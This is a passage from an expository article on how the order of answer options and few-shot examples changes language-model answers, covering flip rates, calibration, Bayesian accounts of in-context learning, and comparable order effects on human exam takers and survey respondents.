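| Logical deduction | 3 | 92.3% | 13.1 | 64.0% | 74.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 84.3% | 22.9 | 72.3% | 43.1 |
| High school chemistry | 4 | 71.9% | 41.8 | 44.8% | 66.5 |
| Professional law | 4 | 66.1% | 24.8 | 48.6% | 50.6 |
| Abstract algebra | 4 | 57.0% | 53.0 | 33.0% | 70.0 |

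The "13% to 75%" range that other papers often quote comes from the two results for logical deduction. Guessing alone can produce a large gap. A model that guessed independently in each of the 24 orders of a four-option question would almost always be right at least once and wrong at least once, so its gap would be close to 100 points. InstructGPT's accuracy on algebra was only 8 points above chance, so its 70-point gap there mostly shows that it could not solve the problems.

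Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that order matters when a model is unsure between its top two or three choices and a preference for certain positions, which can differ from question to question, decides between them. They had no direct measure of either model's confidence, so they tested for uncertainty indirectly. The gap tended to grow with the error rate, and more than 60% of the questions on which GPT-4 was sensitive to order were sensitive for InstructGPT too. Chance alone would produce about as much overlap, because InstructGPT's gaps average 61 points, so the overlap is weak evidence that both models find the same questions difficult. The researchers also asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and the models answered yes for over 94% of the sensitive questions. This proves little without a figure for the other questions, because a model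 that answers yes to nearly everything would give the same result.

Their experiments with the top two choices are more informative. They had the models rank the options and then deleted all but the first two. GPT-4 scored 84.2% on CommonsenseQA with two options, almost the same as with five, so the unlikely options had not been causing its errors. They also fixed the top two choices in neighbouring places and reordered only the rest, which left between 1% and 38% of the original gap. But much of that reduction was automatic, because fixing two options leaves only 6 of the 120 possible orders with five options, 2 of 24 with four, and 1 of 6 with three.

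### How large a lead order can overturn

The formula that multiplies belief by prior makes the conjecture precise. Suppose the model's favourite content has belief $b_1$ and its closest rival has belief $b_2$, and the order puts them under letters with priors $p_1$ and $p_2$. The model chooses the rival if

$$p_2\, b_2 > p_1\, b_1, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \frac{b_1}{b_2} < \frac{p_2}{p_1}.$$

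The answer changes only if the ratio of the beliefs is smaller than the ratio of the priors. In the silicon example, the ratio of the priors is at most 2. The table compares a narrow lead with a wide one when the competing answer has the favoured letter.

| Beliefs | Ratio of beliefs | Favourite at B | Rival at A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 1.33 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | Rival |
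| 0.8 and 0.1 | 8 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | Favourite |

In the first case, the silicon question, the model answers sulfide in the 6 of 24 orders that put sulfide at A, and oxide in the other 18. In the second case, the model gives the same answer in every order.

The condition also shows that the fourth explanation requires letter and position preferences to be modest. A lead of 0.8 to 0.1 survives reordering only if the priors differ by less than a factor of eight. The preferences can't be zero, though, because then even a near-tie would give the same answer in every order. This explanation uses the same formula as the third and differs mainly in how strong the preferences are compared with a typical lead.

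If order only decides questions the model is unsure of, answers that go against a model's position bias should be right more often, because an option needs a larger lead to overcome that bias. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), which tested whether models can pick out their own writing, found that models tended to be more accurate when they chose against their usual bias.

### Separating how often answers change from where they go

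A common way to measure bias is to count how often a model picks each letter and take the standard deviation of the shares. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, proved that this score is a product of two quantities. Their method rotates the options as PriDe does. If the model always picks the same content, its answers then land once on every letter and can't make the shares uneven. Only questions with changing answers can, so

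$$\text{bias score} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{skew},$$

where the skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among the flipping questions alone.

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions, each in four option orders, which gives 400 answers. On 80 questions its choice is stable, so those answers fall evenly, 80 on each letter. On the other 20 its choice flips, and those 80 answers fall 40 on A, 20 on B, and 10 each on C and D. The letter shares for the flipping questions are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%, with a standard deviation of 15.3 points. For all 400 answers, the shares are 30%, 25%, 22.5% and 22.5%, and the standard deviation is 3.06 points, which is 20% of 15.3 because 20% of the questions flip. A model that flipped on 40 questions with half the skew would get the same bias score, even though order changes its answers on twice as many questions.

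Ok and colleagues applied this to 41 open-weight models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 12 tests, using likelihood scoring. Across all combinations of model and test, the rank correlation between flip rate and accuracy was −0.947, so the more accurate models flipped much less. The correlation between skew and accuracy was only −0.333. The skew instead followed the models' letter preferences, and the changing answers leaned strongly towards the letters that the estimated prior favoured. It therefore seems that uncertainty mainly determines how often answers change, while letter preference mainly determines which letters they change to. Flips can also occur with no measurable lean. In a 12-option experiment in *Maya a1* (2026), 24 random orders changed the model's answer on 10.7% of questions, but the position of the right answer had no detectable effect on accuracy.

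Part of the −0.947 correlation follows from arithmetic. A question whose answer flips must be answered wrong at least once, so with $K$ options and accuracy $A$, the flip rate can't exceed $K(1 - A)$. A model that is 95% accurate on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them, whatever the cause. At accuracies of 75% or less, the limit for four options is 100%, so it doesn't constrain the flip rate, but the correlation in that range was still −0.881.

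More direct evidence comes from individual questions. Ok and colleagues measured the difference between the two highest letter probabilities in the original order, then compared questions whose answers changed when the options were reordered with questions whose answers stayed the same. In random pairs with one question of each kind, the question whose answer changed had the smaller difference typically about 85% of the time. Difficulty could explain this result, so they repeated the comparison using only questions that a model got wrong in every order. Questions where the wrong answer changed still had a smaller difference than those where it stayed the same in 76% of pairs, which supports the view that close competition between options matters in addition to difficulty.

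If a model is so nearly tied between two answers that chance can decide, its answer should sometimes change even when the order stays the same. Ok and colleagues tested this on three commercial models, using 535 MMLU questions. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a different answer on 1.7% of questions when they repeated the same prompt and on 1.6% when they changed the order. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 6.2% and 6.7%. Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer clearly more often with a new order (21.0% compared with 16.8%). Anyone who measured these models' flip rates without repeating the same prompt would therefore attribute to order many changes that happen anyway.

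This view doesn't hold for every model. JEV, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, chooses among supplied options without writing a reply. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), it chose the same one of two political statements on 98.6% of exact repeats, but swapping the statements changed its choice on 8.5% to 8.8% of pairs. Variation between exact repeats accounts for only a small part of those changes.

### Making the same questions harder

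These are all correlations, and Ok and colleagues make no causal claim. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, came closer to a causal test by varying the uncertainty directly. They asked 7,609 Italian reading questions, each with the right answer and a plausible wrong one, in both answer orders. The model received the passage containing the answer in one condition but not in the other. The table shows accuracy when the right answer came first and when it came second.

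| Model | With the passage | Without the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 94.0% / 84.6% | 66.2% / 28.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93.0% / 90.9% | 76.5% / 61.2% |
| Phi-4 | 92.3% / 91.2% | 63.7% / 76.1% |
| Gemini 2 | 93.0% / 91.3% | 69.3% / 76.2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 91.8% / 90.7% | 69.5% / 66.2% |

Removing the passage increased the difference between the two orders in all five models, as the fourth explanation predicts. Llama's figures overstate the change somewhat, because without the passage it gave no valid reply to 2,026 questions in one order and 507 in the other. If invalid replies were counted as wrong, leaving them out reduces Llama's difference from 37 points to about 32.

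Gemma lost more than 20 points of accuracy without the passage, so it must have been much less certain, but the order still made a difference of only 3.3 points. Uncertainty allowed a preference to affect the answers, but Gemma had little consistent preference on these questions.

Uncertainty also doesn't explain which position a model prefers. When Labruna and colleagues asked which of two answers to a question was more useful, Gemma scored 73.6% when the more useful answer came first and 56.3% when it came second. When they asked which of two replies in an online debate was more persuasive, it scored 30.2% when the more persuasive reply came first and 82.3% when it came second. All five models favoured the second reply in the debates. The researchers suggest that models may have learned from online discussions that the stronger argument often comes later, as a rebuttal. The preference that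 breaks ties would then be a learned habit, as in the first explanation.

### Why high accuracy can hide a preference

If order acts only on near-ties, a model with a strong letter preference will look unbiased on an easy test. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, tested four commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on questions from five MMLU subjects, using every order of the answer options. Position bias was statistically detectable only when a model's basic accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, models make too few errors to reveal a pattern. The 24,000 runs come to about 50 questions per model and subject if each order was run once, so a model with 96% accuracy would have made about two questions' worth of errors in each subject. Tamba concludes that the missing signal in the strongest models means their bias couldn't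 be measured, not that they are unbiased.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's preference for the last option, for example, came to light in a test where Ovcharov had hidden the questions.

The same caution applies to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which reports no position bias in eight models on 1,037 questions from a law school admission test. Shuffling the options changed the results on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for the leading models and 25% to 30% for small ones, with gains and losses about equal. That balance alone can't rule out a letter preference, because if right answers are spread evenly over the letters before and after a shuffle, about as many move to the favoured letter as away from it. The study also found that the models chose the letters about equally often, which is better evidence against a preference.

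The lower limit of Tamba's range is harder to reconcile with the fourth explanation. A model below 60% accuracy should have more near-ties, so a constant preference should be easier to see, as it was for Llama in the Italian questions. Tamba attributes the lower limit to the load of processing the options, which would hide the differences between subjects. Many answers can still change when the position pattern is weak, since Ok and colleagues found the highest flip rates at low accuracy.

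### Rating scales

The reassuring part of the fourth explanation is that order should matter little for a competent model. Rating scales are a problem for it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Choices, Fewer Decisions*, tested nine direct-decision models, which receive a text, a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option instead of writing a reply. These were JEV, three open models called KEV that imitate it, and five from the StartLux Decision family. Some tasks asked for a level on a scale, such as how toxic a comment is, and others asked for one of several unordered categories. Each model handled every item in the original order and two random ones. Four of the nine show the pattern:

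| Model | Accuracy on scales, original / random orders | Same answer in both random orders, scales | Same answer in both random orders, categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.13 | 27.0% / 26.9% | 74.4% | 98.2% |
| StartLux, 0.8 billion parameters | 25.6% / 25.9% | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| KEV, 9 billion | 25.8% / 25.3% | 59.9% | 96.8% |
| KEV, 4 billion | 24.6% / 24.9% | 58.1% | 96.3% |

Random orders changed average accuracy by less than 1 point for all nine models, but two random orders gave different ratings for 22% to 42% of the items. Accuracy was near 25%, so many of these changes could have been from one wrong rating to another, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

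A defender of the near-tie view can reply that it predicts this, because adjacent levels of a scale mean almost the same thing and so will often be nearly tied. When Gao and colleagues divided the same scales into 14 levels instead of 2, the top option's average lead in the two larger KEV models fell from at least 50 points to between 4 and 6. But near-ties are then a normal part of the task, not limited to a few questions the model finds hard. Someone who uses such a model to grade essays could change a large share of the marks by listing the grades in another order.

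The comparison between models is a more serious problem for this view. The smallest StartLux model and the 9-billion-parameter KEV have almost the same accuracy, but KEV changed its rating on 40% of the items and StartLux on 24%. Closeness doesn't explain the difference. StartLux should have flipped more, because its top option led by an average of 11 points over a larger set of rating tasks, compared with 18 for KEV. However, its probabilities moved only about half as far between orders. As in the flip condition, how far reordering moves the probabilities matters as much as the size of the lead, and a flip rate alone can't separate the two effects.

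The effect of order on ratings isn't limited to direct-decision models, which are an unusual type. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that ordinary language models rating texts on a five-point scale also had position preferences, and the preferred position differed from model to model.

### What near-ties leave unexplained

Some flips don't look like near-ties. Ok and colleagues give the example of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answering a question about which type of energy a radiator gives off. In the original order, heat was at A and the model chose it. When the options were rotated, the model chose whichever one was at A, first electrical, then solar, then light. In each of these three orders, heat and the option at A shared practically all of the probability. Solar got 56% at A but almost nothing at B or D, so its content alone didn't make it nearly as likely as heat.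 The belief-times-prior formula could produce these numbers only with a preference for A many times stronger than the factor of 2 in the silicon example. One example can't show how common such cases are, but this one fits the third explanation better than the fourth.

The view also explains little about questions that a model gets wrong in every order. A model can be confident in a wrong answer, and a low flip rate then reflects that confidence rather than knowledge. When the model's answer in the original order was wrong, the probability difference predicted much less reliably whether its answers in the other orders would disagree. Given one question whose answer changed with the order and one whose answer did not, it ranked the two correctly only 63% of the time, compared with 84% when the original answer was right.

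The largest gap in this account is in explaining the effects of prompt format. Breaking ties arbitrarily lowers accuracy on the undecided questions to chance, but not far below it. A preference for certain answer positions can lower accuracy further if the tester always puts the right answer in a position the model disfavours, which is how Llama fell to 28.8% on two-option questions. The FormatSpread experiments did not use this arrangement, but one layout still made the largest Llama 2 model wrong on 96% of the questions in a two-choice task. That layout must have changed which answers the model preferred, not just settled ties.

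## What the order of examples shows about learning from a prompt

A fixed preference for a letter or position can't explain why the order of the few-shot examples matters. The effect is also relevant to a dispute about how models use the examples. On one view, the model infers a rule from them, such as "label each review by its sentiment", and applies it to the new question. On the other, it continues a text in which certain words have followed others. The order of the examples has no obvious relevance to inferring a rule, but it matters for predicting text because the last few lines of a document are usually a better guide to the next line than earlier ones.

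### A learner that ignores order

Bayesian inference is the standard model of a learner that ignores order. It starts with a probability for each possible rule $r$ and multiplies it by the probability that the rule gives to each observed label $y_i$ for its text $x_i$:

$$P(r \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_n, y_n) \propto P(r) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x_i, r).$$

Suppose the examples are "Subpar acting", labelled Negative, and "Beautiful film", labelled Positive. The rule "name the sentiment" gives these labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the rule "name the opposite" gives them 0.1 and 0.2. The products are 0.72 and 0.02. If both rules were equally likely at the start, the first now has a probability of 0.72/0.74, or 97%. Swapping the examples doesn't change either product.

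Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models meet a condition that Bayesian learners must meet when the order of examples carries no information. Suppose a Bayesian learner has seen the results of 50 such examples, all patients in a drug trial. Its forecast for patient 51 must equal its forecast for patient 100. If it invents results for the patients in between and adds them to its data, its forecasts must stay the same on average, because invented results contain no new information. On simple artificial data, they found that the condition held when models generated short runs of data, but that predictions drifted over longer runs. They concluded that models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4 do not learn from prompts in a Bayesian way.

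### Swings of almost forty points

Work on GPT-3 had already shown that the order of examples in a prompt can affect accuracy. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version one positive and one negative film review, both labelled, and asked it to classify others. Its accuracy was 88.5% when the negative example came first, but 51.3%, about the same as guessing, when the positive example came first.

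Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four film reviews, two of each label, on four sizes of GPT-2 and on versions of GPT-3 with up to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Larger models often varied less, but even models with billions of parameters varied widely when classifying sentences as subjective or objective. Adding examples raised GPT-2's accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation.

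If some orders taught the task better, they should have helped every model. But with one order, the largest GPT-2 scored 88.7% and the next size down scored 51.6%. Across the 24 orders, the rank correlation between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 was only 0.05. That correlation is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 result. In the main experiments, the largest GPT-3 scored 93.9% on film reviews with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so its ranking of the orders is probably mostly due to chance and wouldn't be repeated in another model.

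### Recent labels and frequent labels

Zhao and colleagues traced much of the instability to three biases. The first is majority-label bias, a tendency to predict the label that occurs most often among the examples. The second is recency bias, a tendency to predict labels that appear near the end of the prompt. When the prompt contained two positive reviews followed by two negative ones, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 strongly favoured Negative. Recency could also outweigh the majority. After three positive examples followed by one negative, the model answered Negative almost 90% of the time, although half of the test reviews were positive.

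The third, common-token bias, is a preference for words that are frequent in the training text. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". This bias doesn't depend on the examples, so only recency bias can directly explain why the same four examples work differently in another order.

Recency bias fits the first explanation well. Lists in ordinary text often group similar items, so a third negative review is a reasonable continuation after two others. The bias is harmful only because the tester shuffled the reviews. It also resembles the preference for a letter in the third explanation, except that recency bias is created by the prompt and can be reversed by reordering the examples.

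### Calibration with an empty input

If the prompt adds a constant preference for one label, a tester can measure it by asking about a text with no content. Zhao and colleagues call this contextual calibration. After the two examples about the subpar acting and the beautiful film, in that order, they entered "N/A" as the review to classify. GPT-3 gave Positive a probability of 61.8%, although "N/A" expresses no sentiment. The correction divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input:

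$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{examples}, x)}{P(y \mid \text{examples}, \text{N/A})}.$$

The label with the highest score becomes the answer. Suppose a lukewarm review gets 55% for Positive and 45% for Negative. Positive then scores 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 and Negative scores 0.45/0.382 = 1.18, so the answer changes to Negative. Scaling the scores to add up to 1 gives 43% for Positive.

Suppose the negative example comes last instead, and the model gives "N/A" only a 40% probability of being Positive. The results below assume that order changes only this preference. All the numbers except the 61.8% are invented.

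| Probability of Positive | Positive example last | Negative example last |
|---|---|---|
| "N/A" | 61.8% | 40.0% |
| Lukewarm review | 55.0% | 33.5% |
| Lukewarm review after calibration | 43.0% | 43.0% |

The order of the examples decides the answer until calibration makes the probability the same for both orders. Calibration uses the same arithmetic as PriDe, but with the empty input instead of the rotated options.

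Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three inputs with no content, one of them blank. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with four examples, calibration raised accuracy on sorting news articles from 61.0% to 85.9%, and the standard deviation across different sets of examples fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. But on a test of whether one sentence implies another, accuracy with eight examples fell from 66.2% to 65.5%.

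In one of their cases, a bad prompt led GPT-3 to label too many film reviews positive, but when the researchers required a probability of at least 68% for Positive instead of 50%, it was right 94% of the time. The model had therefore given nearly all the positive reviews a higher probability of being positive than the negative ones. The prompt had raised these probabilities overall without damaging the model's ability to tell the reviews apart.

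The effect of order isn't always such a simple shift. When Lu and colleagues applied the same calibration to the largest GPT-2 with two examples, accuracy rose considerably but still varied a lot between prompts. Either order also changed how the model ranked the reviews, or the empty input was a poor measure of the shift.

### Choosing an order without the right answers

Lu and colleagues noticed that most bad orders made the model give nearly every review the same label. This suggested a way to find good orders without any labelled test questions:

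1. The program writes out all 24 orders of the four examples.
2. It uses each order as a prompt and lets the model continue the text, which produces new reviews with labels. It pools the reviews and discards the labels, which may be wrong.
3. With each order in turn as the prompt, the model labels every review in the pool.
4. For each order, the program calculates the share of reviews that received each label, and the entropy of these shares, which is higher the more even they are.
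5. It keeps the four orders with the highest entropy.

The researchers call the score in the fourth step global entropy. On a scale where an equal split between two labels scores 1, an order that produces 95% positive labels scores 0.29. A variant, local entropy, averages the uncertainty of the individual predictions, so orders that make the model very confident in every prediction score low.

The largest GPT-2 averaged 66.8% accuracy on film reviews across all orders. The four orders with the highest global entropy averaged 81.8%, and the four best orders averaged 86.1%. The method recovered more than three quarters of the possible gain without using any right answers. Across all models and 11 tasks, accuracy rose by an average of 13% of its original value, which is less than 13 percentage points.

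Balance is only an indirect sign of quality. A model that assigned labels at random would get the highest possible score, and the method can favour the wrong orders if the true labels are uneven. On a question-sorting task with uneven categories, the method lowered the smallest GPT-2's accuracy from 49.2% to 46.1%. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) adds that entropy over labels has no meaning for open-ended answers, which have no fixed set of labels, and that the number of possible orders soon becomes too large to search. Four examples have 24 possible orders, and eight have 40,320.

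### Example order in current models

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, tested ten models in June 2026. Each model rated 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, after 25 examples, five for each rating. The researchers changed one thing at a time:

- For example order, they used four sequences of the same examples: the original one, one sorted from negative to positive, one sorted the other way, and a random one.
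- For label mapping, they reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant very positive and 5 very negative, both in the instruction and in the examples.
- For placement, they put the examples before the sentence to be rated, after it, or half on each side.

The table shows flip rates for six of the ten models. The last column gives the flip rate when the same prompt ran twice with random sampling. The other columns come from runs in which the model always picked its most probable token.

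| Model | Example order | Label mapping | Placement | Same prompt twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 14.0% | 13.5% | 4.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 12.0% | 17.0% | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0% | 8.5% | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0% | 10.5% | 61.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.5% | 18.0% | 34.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.0% | 19.5% | 39.4% | 6.0% |

The order column counts a sentence as flipped if its rating differs across any of the four sequences, while the mapping column compares only two prompts. The order figures will therefore tend to be higher even if both changes have the same effect. If we instead measured how often two sequences give a sentence different ratings, GPT-5.4's 18% could be as low as 9%.

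Wang and colleagues attribute all these flips to the changes in the prompt, because picking the most probable token should always give the same result. But commercial services don't guarantee this, and the researchers reran identical prompts only with random sampling. Chance probably doesn't explain the flips by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which repeated all 200 ratings even with random sampling. The evidence for an order effect is weak for Qwen 3.7 Plus.

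A change in the task explains Sonnet's 61.5% for placement more simply than a failure to learn does. When all the examples come last, the prompt ends with an example that already has its label, and the model has to go back and fill in the blank for the new sentence far above. This changes the task more than sorting the examples does, and Sonnet's accuracy fell by 26 points.

The flip rates also don't show whether recency bias persists. If it does, ratings should be higher when the very positive examples come last.

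The researchers then varied the prompt for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. Merging the five ratings into two lowered the flip rate between a random order of examples and one sorted from negative to positive by 47.4 points. This supports the fourth explanation, because neighbouring ratings are often nearly tied, but the prompts with two ratings also contained fewer examples. Replacing the colon after each field name with a space raised the flip rate between the random order and one sorted from positive to negative by 11.2 points.

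In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of example order with the effect of example choice. They combined ten sets of examples with ten orders and tested 15 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters or were in the small GPT-5 nano class. The standard deviation in accuracy averaged 1.97 points when the order changed and 2.25 points when the examples changed. Both effects are much smaller than the swings of 2021, but order appears to matter almost as much as the choice of examples.

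That near-equality may be partly an artefact of random variation between runs, which would add to both figures and pull their ratio towards 1. GPT-5 nano and the two DeepSeek models, all of which reason before answering, had ratios between 0.85 and 1.01, as one would expect if their answers varied between runs. Li and colleagues also found that the best order for one set of mathematics problems gave only average results on another. But they defined an order by shuffling an alphabetical list of the examples, so applying the same shuffle to two sets of problems doesn't produce comparable orders.

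*Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave models up to 2,000 items and asked which label the majority had. The order of the items doesn't affect the correct answer, but accuracy still differed between order patterns. Changing the instructions for three of the models, including reminding them to use every item, had mixed effects. Asking these models to write their own prompts lowered overall accuracy in all three.

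### Learning can depend on order too

Order dependence does rule out exact Bayesian inference over an unordered set. It doesn't follow that the model infers no rule, because many learning methods depend on order. Consider a program that estimates the probability $w$ that the next label is Positive. It starts at 0.5 and moves halfway towards each label $y$ it sees, with 1 for Positive and 0 for Negative:

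$$w_{\text{new}} = w + 0.5\,(y - w).$$

When the program sees Negative and then Positive, $w$ goes from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.625. When it sees Positive and then Negative, $w$ goes from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.375. The program learns from both examples but gives more weight to the second, which is recency bias. If its step shrinks from 1/2 for the first example to 1/3 for the second, $w$ ends at 0.5 in both orders, so recency bias can come from the size of the steps. People can learn rules even though their judgements also depend on the order in which they receive evidence.

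Zhao and colleagues point out that the order of examples is usually an afterthought in standard machine learning. Order can affect ordinary training too, since it updates a model one batch of examples at a time, but it takes small steps and goes through the data many times, so most of the effect averages out. A model processes a prompt only once, and the prompt may contain only four examples. Swings of almost 40 points show that early models learned from prompts badly or not at all, but they don't show which.

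*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) treats order dependence as a sign of learning, because the order of worked solutions should matter if the model builds on each one as it processes the next. As more examples were added, results varied less between orders on tasks that need no reasoning and more on reasoning tasks. The paper takes this as support for a learning process, but each standard deviation was calculated from only five orders, and a long prompt of worked solutions may also be unstable for other reasons.

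Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that Falck and colleagues ruled out exact Bayesian prediction, and ask how much a model loses by depending on order. They measure the loss in bits, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra surprise from using the model's probabilities $q$ instead of the Bayesian ones $b$. If $q_g$ are the model's probabilities with order $g$ and $\bar{q}$ is their average over all orders, then

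$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\text{KL}(b \,\|\, q_g) = \text{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar{q}) + J,$$

where $J$ is never negative and is the cost of using a single order. On sequences of 256 random symbols, the loss for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 was 0.020 bits per prediction with two symbols and 0.039 bits with four. The researchers had mixed a small uniform probability into the model's predictions, but almost all of the probability was already on valid symbols.

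Example order can noticeably change a model's predictions even when it adds little loss. Suppose the Bayesian probability of Positive is 0.7, and the model gives 0.6 in one order and 0.8 in the other. The average is exactly right, so the whole loss comes from order, and it is only 0.036 bits. Yet the model's probability moves by 20 percentage points, enough to change the answer if the correct value were close to 0.5. A model can therefore be nearly Bayesian by this measure and still have a noticeable flip rate. Predicting symbols from their frequencies is also much simpler than inferring what a set of labelled reviews has in common.

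### Testing for the rule itself

Reversing the label mapping is a better test of whether a model has inferred a rule. If a model kept using 5 for very positive after the scale was reversed, the meaning of every rating except neutral would change. The ten 2026 models changed the meaning of at most 19.5% of their ratings, so they followed the new mapping on most sentences. But the instruction stated the mapping in words, so the models may have taken it from the instruction rather than from the examples.

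Wang and colleagues tested the two sources separately with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3. When they removed the description of the scale, so that only the examples showed what the numbers meant, the flip rate under a reversed mapping rose by 48.8 points. When they kept the description and removed all the examples, it rose by only 6.9 points, and accuracy improved by 7.1 points. This model evidently learned the mapping mainly from the instruction and often failed to infer it from the examples alone.

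A model also learns to sort film reviews by sentiment during training, so the examples in the prompt may mostly indicate which familiar task to perform. This would fit earlier work, cited by Wang and colleagues, in which models stayed fairly accurate even when the examples had wrong labels. A model that uses examples this way applies a rule it learned in training rather than from the prompt.

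## Whether people are swayed by answer order too

A careful reader would choose oxide wherever it appeared in the list. But many exam takers don't know every answer, and many survey respondents have no firm opinion. Answer order might sway them much as it sways a model.

### Exams

People who guess favor some answer positions over others. In *Guess Where*, Attali and Bar-Hillel (2003) found that on an isolated question, people preferred the middle options to the first and last by up to 3 or 4 to 1. People who write such questions put the right answer in the middle about as often, so guessing a middle option can improve a score. If the right answer to a four-option question is B or C 75% of the time, and each equally often, someone who always guesses B will be right 37.5% of the time instead of 25%.

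Guessing a middle option gains less in real exams, because testers balance the answer key so that the right answer appears about equally often in each place. Candidates also spread their answers more evenly over a whole exam than their answers to single questions would suggest. In a typical four-option test, about 55% of wrong answers were in the two middle places, compared with 50% if people had no preference. This was still enough to make questions easier when the right answer was in the middle. Those questions also separated strong candidates from weak ones less well, because weak candidates who guessed the middle got the mark.

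Some large exams list the options in a different order in different booklets to prevent copying, which creates a natural experiment. Hohensinn and Baghaei (2017), in *Does the position of response options in multiple-choice tests matter?*, analysed the answers of 21,642 candidates for master's programmes in English in Iran. They extended the Rasch model, the basis of PromptEval, so that a question's difficulty is the sum of one number for its content and another for the position of the right answer. The last column below shows what their estimates mean for a candidate who has a 50% chance of answering correctly when the right answer comes first.

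| Place of the right answer | Added difficulty | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 50.0% |
| Second | 0.011 | 49.7% |
| Third | 0.057 | 48.6% |
| Fourth | 0.067 | 48.3% |

In *Innocuous Exam Features?*, Franco and Povea (2024) found a slightly larger effect in the entrance exam of Colombia's top public university. Each of 95,873 applicants received one of 14 booklets at random. Applicants answered correctly about 44% of the time when the right answer was at A, slightly less often when it was at B or C, and 2.3 percentage points less often when it was at D. The drop at D was 3.4 points for the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants and 1.4 points for the highest-scoring fifth. When a booklet's share of right answers at D in mathematics was one standard deviation above average, the applicant's chance of admission to their preferred subject fell by 3%.

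Franco and Povea suggest that applicants stop at the first answer that looks right, or run out of time to read the others. In 2020, when the university collected the question paper after the mathematics section, the loss at D grew steadily towards the end of that section, as one would expect under time pressure. Guessing may also explain part of the effect.

*Position of Correct Option and Distractors Impacts Responses to Multiple-Choice Items* (Lions, Dartnell and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments within a national test in Chile that 195,715 people took, which again found small but systematic effects. Studies agree less on the direction of the effect than on its size. The Iranian and Colombian candidates did best when the right answer came first, while Attali and Bar-Hillel found an advantage when it was in the middle. An older study by Cizek, summarized by Hohensinn and Baghaei,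 found no link between the answer's position and the question's difficulty when 759 medical candidates had to find answers in a list of 30 options.

### Surveys

Order can matter much more in surveys, where there is no right answer to guide a person's choice. In *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) proposed an explanation of when people choose an option more often because it is listed first and when they do so because it is listed last.

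If people read the options on a card, they should choose the first ones more often. Early options set the standard for judging the others, and people think about them more carefully because their minds aren't yet full of other options. People also tend to settle for the first acceptable answer, which psychologists call satisficing. If an interviewer reads the options aloud, people should choose the last ones more often, because each new option interrupts their thinking about the previous one and interviewers usually pause longest after the last. In a long spoken list, people may also favor the first options because they remember the beginning and end best.

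Krosnick and Alwin tested the first prediction with a 1984 survey of American adults. Interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities and asked which three were most desirable in a child. Of the people who gave complete answers, 905 saw the standard order and 446 saw the reverse. The table shows how many chose each of five qualities.

| Quality | Place in the standard order | Standard order | Reversed order |
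|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1 | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Is honest | 3 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Has good sense and sound judgment | 5 | 38.6% | 40.8% |
| Is considerate of others | 11 | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Is a good student | 13 | 6.5% | 16.4% |

Honesty was the most popular choice in both groups, but good manners fell from fifth place to eleventh. The effect was generally stronger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies. It almost disappeared when the interviewers then asked for the three least important qualities, perhaps because people now knew the list and had fewer qualities left to consider.

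The people who saw the standard order were better educated than the other group. Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably made the effect look smaller than it was. Everyone used a card, so the experiment didn't test the prediction about reading aloud.

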